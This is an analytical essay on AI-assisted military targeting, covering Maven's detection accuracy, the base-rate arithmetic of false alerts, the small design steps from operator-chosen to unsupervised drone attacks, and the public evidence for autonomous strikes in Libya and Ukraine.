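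In practice, the boundary is less clear. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that the Maven Smart System outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals in blue. An analyst who sees a yellow box around the truck has received something close to a suggestion before any targets are ranked.

In public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user selects a detected target, and the software also proposes aircraft or weapons that could strike it, ranked by distance, fuel and time. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Hvylya reports that operators still decide which targets take priority. Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where people took part before Maven. When she did her reporting in 2023 and 2024, software was replacing them at three of those points and reducing them to supervisors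 at another. Commanders still made the final decision to strike.

The five outputs leave out a necessary judgment about whether a target is lawful. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, lists a step in which soldiers narrow what they have found to the lawful targets. The label "truck" describes an object's shape, but whether anyone may attack the truck depends on who is in it and what they are doing, which a camera often can't show.

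In October 2019, during the American raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, a man named Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software still made no error, because it had correctly detected a vehicle.

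### Why most alerts can be false

Even if software rarely makes mistakes, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose it classifies 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects.

- Correct alerts: 95% of 50 = 47.5
- False alerts: 1% of 9,950 = 99.5
- Share of alerts that are correct: 47.5 ÷ 147 = about 32%

(The halves are averages over many such days.) So about one alert in three is right. The software errs on only 1% of harmless objects, but there are 199 of them for every target, so false alarms outnumber the targets it detects.

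The proportion of targets therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. This table uses the same two error rates and varies only the number of real targets.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 99.95 | 5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

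The bottom row is like looking for an armored column on an empty road, and the top row is like looking for a few fighters in a city. An army could test its software on the column, find it excellent, then use the same software in the city and get mostly false alerts.

This is hard to see from the software's accuracy. In the original example, the software makes 102 mistakes in 10,000, including the 2.5 targets it misses, so it is about 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would make only 50 mistakes and be 99.5% accurate.

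The software is still useful. An analyst who checks 147 alerts instead of 10,000 objects has far less work and still sees nearly all the targets. One correct alert in three is a good result for a search, but far too few to base an attack on, so a great deal depends on how carefully people check the alerts.

A second source of information can eliminate most false alerts. If a radar with the same error rates examined the 147 flagged objects, and its mistakes were unrelated to the camera's, it would confirm about 45 of the targets and only one of the false alerts. But a decoy built to look like a target on both camera and radar would fool both. Frank Whitworth, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the body responsible for much of Maven's image recognition, told The Cipher Brief that he always wanted several overlapping sources before calling an identification positive.

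### What the published figures show

Few accuracy figures for Maven have been published, and they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, after a week of combat trials, an early version could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in video from ScanEagle surveillance drones. Kraus reports that in Somalia, Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time. The software was working in different places, but both figures could be true even of the same program, which might label most objects correctly and still raise mostly false alerts, as in the example above.

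In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The models have changed since then. The figures also don't include a false alert rate, so readers can't calculate what share of Maven's alerts was correct.

More recent official figures are mostly about speed. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that Maven's models produced results with 80% less delay than a year before, and that his agency handled millions of detections a day. He also said a team of 20 had matched or exceeded the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. The smaller team was working in an exercise, not a war. Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about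 which targets to choose or dismiss, which is one every 3.6 seconds.

A fast system can still make many mistakes. At a million detections a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 10,000 errors. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, judges that algorithms can examine more material than people can, though not necessarily more accurately.

Several conditions make recognition harder:

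- **Unfamiliar terrain.** Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. In early 2022 it was not ready for Ukraine's snow or for Russian tanks. Engineers gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv.
- **Weather and water.** When the Pentagon tried to teach Maven's algorithms to recognize Chinese warships from small drone boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Radar and infrared sensors can see through some cloud and darkness, but a model trained on ordinary video has to learn their images separately.
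- **Size and concealment.** Whitworth compared the task with a passport gate, where a traveler's face fills about 80% of the picture. An object that his agency looks for in a satellite image fills about 0.02%, and its owner is often trying to hide it.
- **Camouflage and decoys.** CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says recognition software can see through some disguises that fool the human eye. It adds that the models need constant new data from the battlefield because the enemy keeps improving its disguises.

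A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to a particular model, place and time. Retraining can restore accuracy fairly quickly, as it did in Ukraine, if someone notices the drop and has the images needed to retrain the model.

People disagree about whether better recognition has saved civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if opposition had not delayed the project. Software could plausibly have spotted something the crew missed. But Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This weakens the claim that Maven saves civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

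### Moving the software onto the aircraft

All of this can happen on the ground, but the drone then has to transmit its video, which takes up a lot of satellite capacity. Software on the aircraft reduces how much the drone has to send.

The Air Force tried this on the Reaper with Agile Condor, a pod containing a powerful computer. General Atomics announced the first flight in September 2020. The pod could detect, identify and track objects using the aircraft's cameras and radar, according to the company's *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020). FlightGlobal describes its purpose as finding, tracking and proposing targets to human commanders, which extends its output to the fifth kind. Aviation Today (2020) reported that classified tests would follow over the next year.

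According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2019), the plan was for the aircraft to use its data link only when it had images and target locations to send. This is a sensible way to save capacity, but it limits what people can check. When the software runs on the ground, analysts also have the full video and can look for what the software missed or see what was happening around a target. With the pod, they might receive only the 147 alerts and never see the other 9,853 objects. The software would then determine what its supervisors could know about, even though they kept every formal power to approve or refuse.

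Agile Condor was also easy to add. It hung from an aircraft that already carried missiles, so nobody needed to design a new weapon around it. The War Zone pointed out that the system's modular design would suit other drones and even crewed aircraft.

Automatic target recognition has proved difficult on smaller drones. Manson reports that it had not worked well on the American attack drones she investigated. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but they arrived late and were hard to fit to many different drones. Some manufacturers preferred their own software, although Manson understands that Maven had more images.

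Ukraine has taken this automation further with cheaper equipment. According to CSIS, the range at which software on Ukrainian drones can recognize targets has grown from about 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. These drones can use the result directly for guidance in the last stage of flight.

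## Why is the step from assisted to automatic attack so small?

A drone that can recognize a truck and steer itself into one has most of what it needs to attack trucks by itself, but a person still has to choose which truck. Removing that choice may take no new equipment, and perhaps only a changed setting. People disagree about whether this makes the step small, because the person choosing the target might also catch a mistake, such as an ambulance that the drone has identified as a truck.

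### One drone in six versions

An army might start by flying an unarmed surveillance drone over a road behind enemy lines while a crew watches its video. The army then adds a missile, which the crew aims by hand. Next it adds software that marks likely targets on the crew's screen and ranks them. After that it adds guidance that steers the missile in the last stage of its flight, but the operator still chooses which truck to hit.

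In the fifth version, the operator draws an area on a map and picks a type of target, such as military trucks. The drone attacks any it finds there unless the operator objects within 20 seconds. The sixth version works the same way but removes the chance to object.

| Version | What the person still decides | What the army changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Where to look and what the objects are | Nothing yet |
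| Manually aimed | Which object to attack, whether to fire, where to aim | Hardware, plus orders allowing its use |
| Target-suggesting | Which suggestions to accept, whether to fire, where to aim | Software, perhaps with a new computer |
| Self-steering | Which object to attack and whether to attack it | Software, perhaps with a computer or camera on board |
| Veto | The area, the type of target, and whether to stop each attack | Software settings and orders |
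| Unsupervised | The area, the type of target, and whether to launch | A setting, or only orders |

Arming the drone is the only change here that always needs hardware. Once the self-steering works, the aircraft can find trucks, rank them and follow one until impact. The operator's click selects a truck from the list and passes it to the guidance. To make the veto version, a programmer replaces the click with a countdown the operator can interrupt. To make the unsupervised version, someone removes the option to interrupt, or a commander tells crews to launch the drone and move on to the next one. The self-steering, veto and unsupervised versions can look identical from the outside.

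The assisted and automatic drones would not always be identical. If the recognition software runs on the ground, the army has to put a computer on the drone before the drone can attack with its link to the ground cut. But the army may have done that years earlier for another reason, as the US Air Force did when it tried out the Agile Condor pod to save satellite capacity.

With the veto version, the attack also goes ahead if the operator is distracted, asleep or undecided, whereas the self-steering drone would not attack. The enemy can even remove the operator's supervision unintentionally, by jamming the radio link. The operator can then no longer object, so the veto drone becomes unsupervised in mid-flight unless its designers made it hold fire whenever it loses contact.

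The step may also be small for the Spice 250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Ordinarily, the aircrew picks a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal working paper from the University of Exeter. Rafael said in 2019 that if a bomb could not find its target, the customer's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether it could attack a different one. The company said a possible later upgrade would let the bomb choose a second target automatically. Sari concludes that the weapon's design does not permanently fix the boundary between human and machine, and that the operator can move it. This is a manufacturer's account of what customers could do, so it doesn't show that any air force has done it.

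### Who selects the target?

If a drone attacks without supervision, or attacks unless its operator vetoes the strike, the operator has chosen an area and a type of target but may never have seen the truck that the drone attacks. It is not obvious whether the operator selected that truck.

Sari argues that selecting a target is a long process of narrowing, and that people and software can each do part of it. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, the alliance's political council first approves broad sets of targets. Staff then look for candidates, research them, check the quality of the intelligence, assess whether an attack would be lawful, and rank those that remain. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object they are aiming at is the one on the list. By this account, people do some of the selecting when they approve "military trucks" as a category, and the software does the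 rest when it picks one truck.

The phrase "the weapon selects its own targets" is less clear than it sounds. A weapon that did all the narrowing down of targets itself would need something close to the resources of an intelligence headquarters on board, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a planner selects nothing. The hard cases are in between, and a weapon can move between them quite easily. Sari notes in a footnote that a lock-on-after-launch missile starts to select targets if its crew widens the search area so that it can attack any member of a class.

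Some arithmetic shows how gradual the step from assisted to automatic attack is. Suppose military trucks are scattered at random across the countryside, with an average of one for every two square kilometers, and a scout has just reported the position of one.

- If the drone may search within 100 meters of that position, the chance of a second truck being there is under 2%. By choosing the area, the operator has in practice chosen the truck.
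- Within one kilometer, there will be one or two other trucks on average.
- Within five kilometers there will be about 39, and the operator has chosen little more than a kind of object.

The only difference is a number in the mission plan. No particular radius marks the point where the operator stops selecting the target.

Diplomats at the United Nations have tried to draw a line anyway. Their draft of June 5, 2026, which Sari analyzes, covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without intervention from their operator. A weapon can still be covered if people fixed the set of possible targets in advance, but not if the people behind the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets." The draft therefore excludes the self-steering drone and includes the unsupervised one. The veto drone is harder to classify, because it is arguable whether an operator who could have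 objected but didn't has intervened.

The negotiators have also had trouble with the word "identify". The chair's draft dropped it in May 2025 on the grounds that "select" already covered it, but it came back in December. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the talks, from noticing an object to judging that the law permits an attack on it. He would drop the word again and have governments spell out which parts of the narrowing people do beforehand and which the weapon does.

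### The argument for gradual drift

The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman predicted much of this sequence in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), an article for the Hoover Institution. Their example is a small armed robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers in a city. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a person, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the person can only veto it. Then its owners realize that an enemy could jam or hack the link between the robot and the person. One way to prevent this is to remove the link, which leaves the robot to follow its own programming.

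Anderson and Waxman expect the human role in controlling weapons to erode "slowly and indistinctly." They doubt that there will be an identifiable moment when a human-controlled weapon becomes a machine-controlled one, although many objections to autonomous weapons assume there will be. They expect armed forces to phase out real-time human decisions to solve "some technological or strategic issue unrelated to autonomy," such as a slow response. If they are right, an army could end up with an autonomous weapon without anyone in it having proposed one.

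Anderson and Waxman thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and might eventually spare civilians, and they opposed a treaty to ban them. They wanted the United States to work out its own standards early, before engineers had settled the designs and governments had spent too much to turn back. In a later version of the argument, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they repeat that these weapons are arriving "one small automated step at a time," and add that cars and financial trading are being automated in the same way.

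In *Off the Leash*, a report for the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, Burt (2018) wants a ban but describes the process in nearly the same way. He calls remotely controlled armed drones a "halfway house" to autonomous weapons because their owners can "bolt on" new features. He expects autonomous drones to emerge as new combinations of existing technologies. His examples include a software upgrade that lets a remotely piloted drone fly itself and an unarmed drone that receives highly automated munitions.

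The description is more credible because people with opposite aims agree on it. But both works are mostly forecasts, and "inevitable" is too strong. Small steps make drift possible, but an army still needs some pressure to take each one. The US Air Force, for example, took the laser designators off its Predators after the Kosovo war and put them back only because a general insisted.

### What pushes armies toward the next version

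**Jamming** is the best-documented pressure toward automatic attack. Drones cause 70 to 80% of the casualties on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Russia's faith in 'error-free' killer robots* (2026), which identifies electronic warfare and the jamming of radio links as the main force behind their development. Both armies have refined two responses. One connects the drone to its operator with a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The other has software choose and attack the target, so there is no link to jam.

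The cable solves the problem of jamming and leaves the operator in charge, since it works with a drone that a pilot aims by hand. But a cable limits where a drone can go, so there is still demand for last-stage guidance, which is enough if the operator can see the target before the link fails. If jamming covers the whole area, the operator never gets to choose a target. A drone that attacks unless the operator objects does not help, because the objection has to travel over the same radio link. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to adopt self-steering drones and then, where it is heavy enough, unsupervised ones, but no reason to adopt the veto version in between.

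**A shortage of operators** favors the veto version. According to CSIS, one strike by a first-person-view drone takes three to six people. Burt reports that the US Air Force already had a strategy to reduce the number of pilots its Reapers needed, by using more automation to let people control several aircraft at once. In The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert writes that military planners who are short of people see Ukraine's autonomous drones as a breakthrough. The evidence that staffing drives these decisions is weaker than the evidence for jamming, because Alpert's piece is an opinion article and Burt's report is eight years old.

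Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a proposed attack, and each drone proposes one every five minutes. With 15 drones, the operator is busy every second. With 30, half the proposals get no attention. If the drones need approval, those attacks don't happen, and the army has bought drones it can't fully use. If the drones attack unless someone stops them, those attacks go ahead without anyone having judged them, though the army could still say that an operator was supervising all 30 drones.

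The need for **speed** has already led militaries to build automatic weapons, mainly for defense. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without an operator's help during the engagement. A missile traveling at 300 meters per second that appears five kilometers away will arrive in about 17 seconds. A truck doing 60 kilometers an hour covers less than 300 meters in that time, so a drone crew can usually take half a minute to decide and still be able to attack it. Speed is therefore a good reason to give a ship's gun a veto mode or an unsupervised one, but a fairly weak reason to give either to a drone watching a road. The reason becomes stronger if the target is another drone, or a rocket launcher that fires and drives away.

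Anderson and Waxman suggest how automation might spread from air combat to ground attack, since fighter aircraft do both. If designers automate the weapons because air combat is too fast for people, the same automation may end up being used against targets on the ground, where that reason hardly applies.

Automating attacks can save money because machines, as Burt notes, need no pay, leave or pensions. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who told a British parliamentary group in 2017 that three million Kalashnikovs need three million soldiers, but that three million autonomous weapons would need "$150 million and a couple of programmers." That is $50 per weapon, which seems very low for something with a camera, a computer and explosives. The argument would still hold at ten times that price, because most of the saving is in soldiers. However, Burt also points out that more computing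 power adds weight and drains the battery, which limits how much a small drone can do on its own.

Last-stage guidance may be enough for an army that only wants more hits for its money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $500 drone hits its target one time in five because of jamming, so each hit costs $2,500. If guidance adds $200 to the price and raises the rate to one in two, each hit costs $1,400, and the operator still chooses every target. Moving to the unsupervised version reduces the number of operators needed, which matters most to an army that wants to launch far more drones than it has operators.

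**Fear of falling behind** pushes each side toward whichever version the enemy has, or seems about to have. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine use drones with AI, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, presents the issue as balancing ethics against survival. In McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons technology specialist worries that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing noncombatants.

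Rivalry is the pressure toward automatic attack with the least obvious stopping point. A fiber-optic cable can solve jamming, and more training can produce more operators, but neither addresses the concern that the other side will soon have something better. Still, rivalry does not have to lead a country to copy its opponent's weapons. Anderson and Waxman imagined another country deploying a weapon that finds the source of enemy fire and shoots back, but cannot take civilians into account. The United States would consider such a weapon illegal and would not use it, but would have to defend against it, so they expected the arms race to be mostly about countermeasures.

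### How practice changes the rules

These pressures explain why an army might take the next step, but not why that step would come to seem acceptable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Huelss offer an explanation based on norms, by which they mean standards of appropriate action. Governments can make norms deliberately, by debating and negotiating them. But people also make norms while they design, test and use weapons, usually without saying so, because whatever they do routinely comes to seem normal.

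Bode and Huelss's main example is air defense. Armed forces have used air defense systems with substantial automatic targeting for decades, and this experience has shaped their idea of how much human involvement is enough. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down. The crew had to make the final decision to launch, but Bode and Huelss argue that they lacked the information to doubt the system's output. If this arrangement already counts as human control, a government that wants a stricter standard has to argue against years of accepted practice. Bode and Huelss see a similar effect in armed drones, whose availability seems to have made targeted killing more acceptable to some states.

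The theory is hard to test because nobody records the moment when an unspoken standard changes. The Patriot case also does not fit it perfectly, because a Pentagon advisory panel did question the practice. The panel examined the system's performance in Iraq and reportedly concluded that it had too much autonomy.

The theory does fit the imaginary drone. A crew that has accepted thousands of software suggestions may experience the switch to only vetoing them as a new button on the same screen. Burt reports a related objection that analyzing autonomy one function at a time could normalize it in weapons and let armies develop it piecemeal. The objection is fair, but judging the whole weapon at once would make the individual steps harder to see.

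### Why the last step may be a large one

Software can be good enough to follow a truck that a person has chosen but nowhere near good enough to choose the truck itself. Following it only requires tracking an object the software has already seen, while choosing it requires identifying it correctly among everything else on the road.

In the earlier example, about 100 of the software's 147 alerts were false. With the self-steering drone, an operator looks through the alerts and picks out the real targets. An army that sent unsupervised drones after every alert would attack about 100 harmless objects. For 95% of the attacks to be correct, without missing more targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.025%, a fortyfold improvement that the self-steering drone does not need.

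Even perfect recognition of trucks would not settle whether an attack is lawful. A soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but may be wearing the same uniform and standing beside the same vehicle as a minute earlier. A civilian who joins the fighting can lose protection while doing so. These distinctions depend on what people are doing and why, but a camera mainly records what they look like. Bode and Huelss add that the legal definition of a civilian is not written in a form that is easy to program. Burt raises the possibility of a cruder weapon that kills everyone in an area where a commander has decided there are only fighters. It would not need to tell people apart, but it would kill civilians if the commander were wrong about who was there.

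Sari explains that the law requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is lawful. He divides this duty into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the target's legal status, and connecting all of this to the particular object about to be hit. People using the self-steering drone can do all four for the truck they have chosen, but with the unsupervised drone they decide in advance that military trucks are lawful targets and leave much of the rest to the software. As Sari says, a person can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in view is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

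The step to automatic attack is much smaller for a weapon that targets radars than for one that targets trucks, and it is largest for one that targets people. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals that match a library of enemy air defenses. A matching signal itself puts the object in the target category, and if the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack. A weapon that recognizes trucks by camera relies on learned features of their appearance, which are only a proxy for the facts that determine whether a truck is a lawful target.

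The law also forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Nobody can make that comparison properly without knowing which truck the drone will attack and what is next to it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The drone can send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack and requires a communications link. Software can make the judgment, though almost everyone agrees that current AI is not good enough. Or the drone can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness. All three are harder to build or restrict the drone more than replacing an operator's click with a countdown.

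*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, by a group of Russian drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones flew toward fuel canisters near a petrol station because their developers had trained them to attack such objects. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. In his account, the target category was too broad, the flight path was wrong, and no operator was in a position to see the people and call off the attack. The software did not, by his account, mistake them for canisters.

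The International Committee of the Red Cross concludes from difficulties like these that people must make the legal judgments themselves. Since nobody can intervene later, they must judge every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, when they switch it on. That is realistic only with tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari objects that no one can verify a truck that no one has seen. He argues that the Red Cross view, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, which the organization does not claim.

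In Sari's view, the law allows a machine to do the verifying if it is good enough, but requires people to take part if they can do it better and it is feasible for them to do so. What is feasible depends partly on military needs, so Sari thinks the law can permit handing the whole task to a sufficiently reliable machine when waiting for a person would destroy the advantage of attacking. A commander can therefore use some of the pressures toward autonomy, such as the need for speed, both as a reason to build the unsupervised drone and as part of the argument that using it is lawful.

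The opposing case gives armies a strong reason not to take the last step, especially when the targets are trucks or people, but it is a weaker reason to expect that they won't. The countdown works the same whether or not the drone can recognize a surrendering soldier, so this difficulty holds an army back only if the army tests for it and is willing to keep the operator when the drone fails the test.

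## How far have armed forces gone in practice?

In Ukraine, both armies routinely use drones that can finish an attack on their own after a person has chosen the target. Drones that also choose the target are much rarer. Only a handful of cases are public, and most rest on claims by a manufacturer or a government at war.

A report that a drone "attacked autonomously" may mean only that it flew the last few hundred meters without a radio link. It may also mean that software selected and attacked a target no person had seen. The two attacks look the same to someone on the ground. Telling them apart requires video, computer code or a good witness, but a weapon with no data link may leave neither video nor operator logs, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

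### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier between the government in Tripoli and the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and convoys. That May, New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time, and much of the later coverage presented this as fact.

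The panel's text supports much less. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel did not describe a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or identify anywhom one had killed. It wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, but did not explain how it knew which setting the users had chosen. STM, the manufacturer, was advertising an autonomous mode, so the panel may have been describing the weapon's advertised capabilities.

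Even a drone with no link to its operator could have been following a target the operator had picked a minute earlier. STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a reason to say so once the weapon was notorious, although the company also had a reason to advertise autonomy when looking for buyers. The panel makes a much better case that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, in breach of the embargo, than that it attacked anyone autonomously.

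### What loitering munitions could do by 2023

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop. The software might point out a target, but an operator watching over a two-way link had to authorize the strike and could call it off if the situation changed. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

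People usually cite Israel's radar-hunting Harpy as the exception. Armed forces have had such weapons for over thirty years, but Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any force has used one in its autonomous mode.

The catalogue has more information about targets. Manufacturers first built loitering munitions to attack radars, and later to attack armored vehicles and people. Armed forces have used some of these weapons in cities. Vehicles and people are harder to recognize than radars, and urban settings add to the difficulty.

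Bode and Watts argue that automation has already weakened human control over particular attacks, perhaps making it "more nominal than meaningful." They also acknowledge that open sources reveal little about the control crews exercise in practice. Their evidence is therefore good on what armed forces were buying but fairly thin on what happened afterward, such as how often crews used an advertised abort button.

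### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

A pilot flying a first-person-view drone often loses the video feed just before impact. Jammers tend to be close to valuable targets, and as the drone descends, trees and buildings block the signal between it and the pilot's antenna.

With last-stage guidance, the pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen while the picture is still good. The software records what the target looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers toward it. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying toward the target. It can still miss if a target vehicle drives behind a building, and it may switch to a similar vehicle nearby. Because the pilot found, identified and selected the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition.

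CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that a unit could expect to use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of figures roughly agree, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two. But the figures don't come from a controlled trial. Crews may have saved their better drones for clear weather and easy targets, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

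Judging by known orders, most drones in 2025 probably still depended on a pilot until impact. According to CSIS, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI, or one in 200. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, enough for fewer than 1% of the roughly 4.5 million first-person-view drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. The true share was higher because Ukrainian companies were selling similar devices.

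By January 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also describes AI as already common in the final stage of strikes that people had planned. The evidence for this function is strong because it comes from both sides' equipment and from large orders, rather than from a single incident.

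### The Saker Scout

The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, most closely follows the path from surveillance to automatic attack. Its maker had worked on AI for small businesses, including farms. Ukraine's defense ministry cleared the drone for service in September 2023 for reconnaissance. Its software recognizes military equipment, including camouflaged vehicles, and records the coordinates so that first-person-view drones can attack.

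The scout could also carry bombs. That October, the company told New Scientist that Saker Scouts had already found and attacked targets without an operator, though only on a small scale. If this is true, the same model of drone went very quickly from finding targets for others to bombing them itself, and then to bombing them unsupervised.

The evidence for the unsupervised attacks comes almost entirely from the company. The company gave no date or place that an outsider could check, and no video shows the software making the choice. The ministry's approval shows that the reconnaissance drone existed and that Ukraine wanted it, but does not show that anyone used the autonomous mode. The company said crews mostly kept a person in control.

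### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist published Matthew Sparkes's article *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organized by Ukraine's embassy in London. Kokhanovskyy described a test from about two years earlier, near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

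A Ukrainian team launched ten quadcopters toward the front. They flew three to five kilometers in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode," in which software on each drone searched for targets and attacked them. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reproduces his remark that "there is no connection to the drone at all." The team couldn't see any video either. Afterward it sent piloted drones over the area, and they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

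Software decided more in this case than in any other public case. People chose an area, and the drones did everything else up to the explosion. It is less clear how much the drones did to identify targets. Kokhanovskyy said that everything they saw in the area would be killed, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. That sounds close to the crude weapon Burt imagined in 2018, which kills everyone in a chosen area.

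The evidence is one man's account, and no footage shows a drone hitting anyone. The people who reviewed the results concluded that the drones had caused the deaths, but that part of the front was heavily shelled, so something else could have killed the soldiers or wrecked the truck. Even if the drones killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck, that accounts for about three of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the piloted drones didn't see.

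The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test in mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine was counterattacking around Bakhmut in the summer of 2023, but by mid-2024 it was mainly defending Chasiv Yar. There may have been a local counterattack, or someone may have misremembered.

Ukraine has not confirmed the test. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German news report, treats the story as a manufacturer's claim, which seems right. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and he told reporters that he would love to work without Ukraine's rule against attacks of this kind. But he gave his name and spoke at an official event, and the story was awkward for a government that says it has no such weapons. Everything he described was possible with 2024 technology. The test probably happened in some form, but the deaths are much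 less certain than the headlines suggested.

Kokhanovskyy also said, "We never implemented it." An academic cited in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better. That's possible, since ten drones for three targets isn't an impressive result. But Ukraine's rule could explain the decision just as well, and other officials at the London event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

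### Russian drones

Early claims about Russia resembled those about Libya. In March 2022, photographs appeared to show a Russian KUB loitering munition that had come down in Kyiv, and reporters noticed that its manufacturer, ZALA, had advertised AI that could recognize targets. In May, a CSIS commentary concluded that Russia had probably not used weapons with AI in Ukraine.

The later evidence is better because Ukraine has recovered a lot of hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence examined an upgraded Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and found a small Nvidia computer inside. Its analysts believe the computer can recognize targets and guide the drone in its final approach, according to United24 Media. In June 2025 the same agency said a smaller drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. A computer found in a wreck shows that the drone could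 run such software, but not what the software did on that flight.

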